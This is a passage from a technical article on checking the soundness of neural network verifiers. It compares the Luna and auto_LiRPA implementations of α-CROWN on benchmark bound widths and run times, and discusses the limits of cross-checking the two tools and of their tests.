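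Tobler and colleagues estimate that verifying a program takes about ten times as much effort as writing it. AI may be lowering that figure. Murray used Claude Code and ChatGPT to develop the Rocq proofs for the successor to this certifier, and audited the definitions, axioms and main theorems by hand. Verifying a checker for linear bounds would benefit in the same way, and there would still be much less to verify than in α,β-CROWN.

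### A second implementation

One can also run another verifier and compare the answers. LeCates and Wu's Luna is a good candidate because it implements α-CROWN independently of auto_LiRPA, in C++ instead of Python. It supported 11 of the 16 regular benchmarks from the 2025 competition. On a GPU, both tools finished every problem, and Luna was usually two to three times faster.

| Benchmark | Average width of bounds, Luna | Average width of bounds, auto_LiRPA | Seconds, Luna | Seconds, auto_LiRPA |
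|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 863.74 | 879.27 | 3.94 | 13.06 |
| LinearizeNN (controllers) | 43.44 | 48.35 | 4.95 | 11.92 |
| CIFAR-100 (colour images) | 4.23 | 4.23 | 13.32 | 25.37 |
| CORA | 12,073.44 | 12,067.99 | 5.25 | 11.93 |

Running a second verifier takes little human effort, because the tool already exists and needs no witness. But it repeats the entire optimisation and proves less than a checker does. Luna has about 20,000 lines of code, as many as α,β-CROWN, and its bounds are sound only up to floating-point rounding. Both tools also use the numerical library Torch, so an error in Torch could affect both.

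The widths are also hard to interpret, because two correct tools can return different bounds when they choose different slopes and intermediate intervals. Luna's bounds for LinearizeNN are about 10% narrower than auto_LiRPA's. LeCates and Wu attribute such differences to better design, which is plausible, but an unsound bound would look narrower too. A comparison exposes an error only when the results contradict each other, for example when one tool's lower bound exceeds the other's upper bound.

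Luna's own tests have a similar weakness. Some of them check that CROWN's bounds are at least as tight as those from interval propagation, which catches bounds that are too loose but not bounds that are too tight to be valid. The test with sample inputs suggested earlier for safe bounds can catch overly tight bounds, but only if they exclude one of the sampled outputs.
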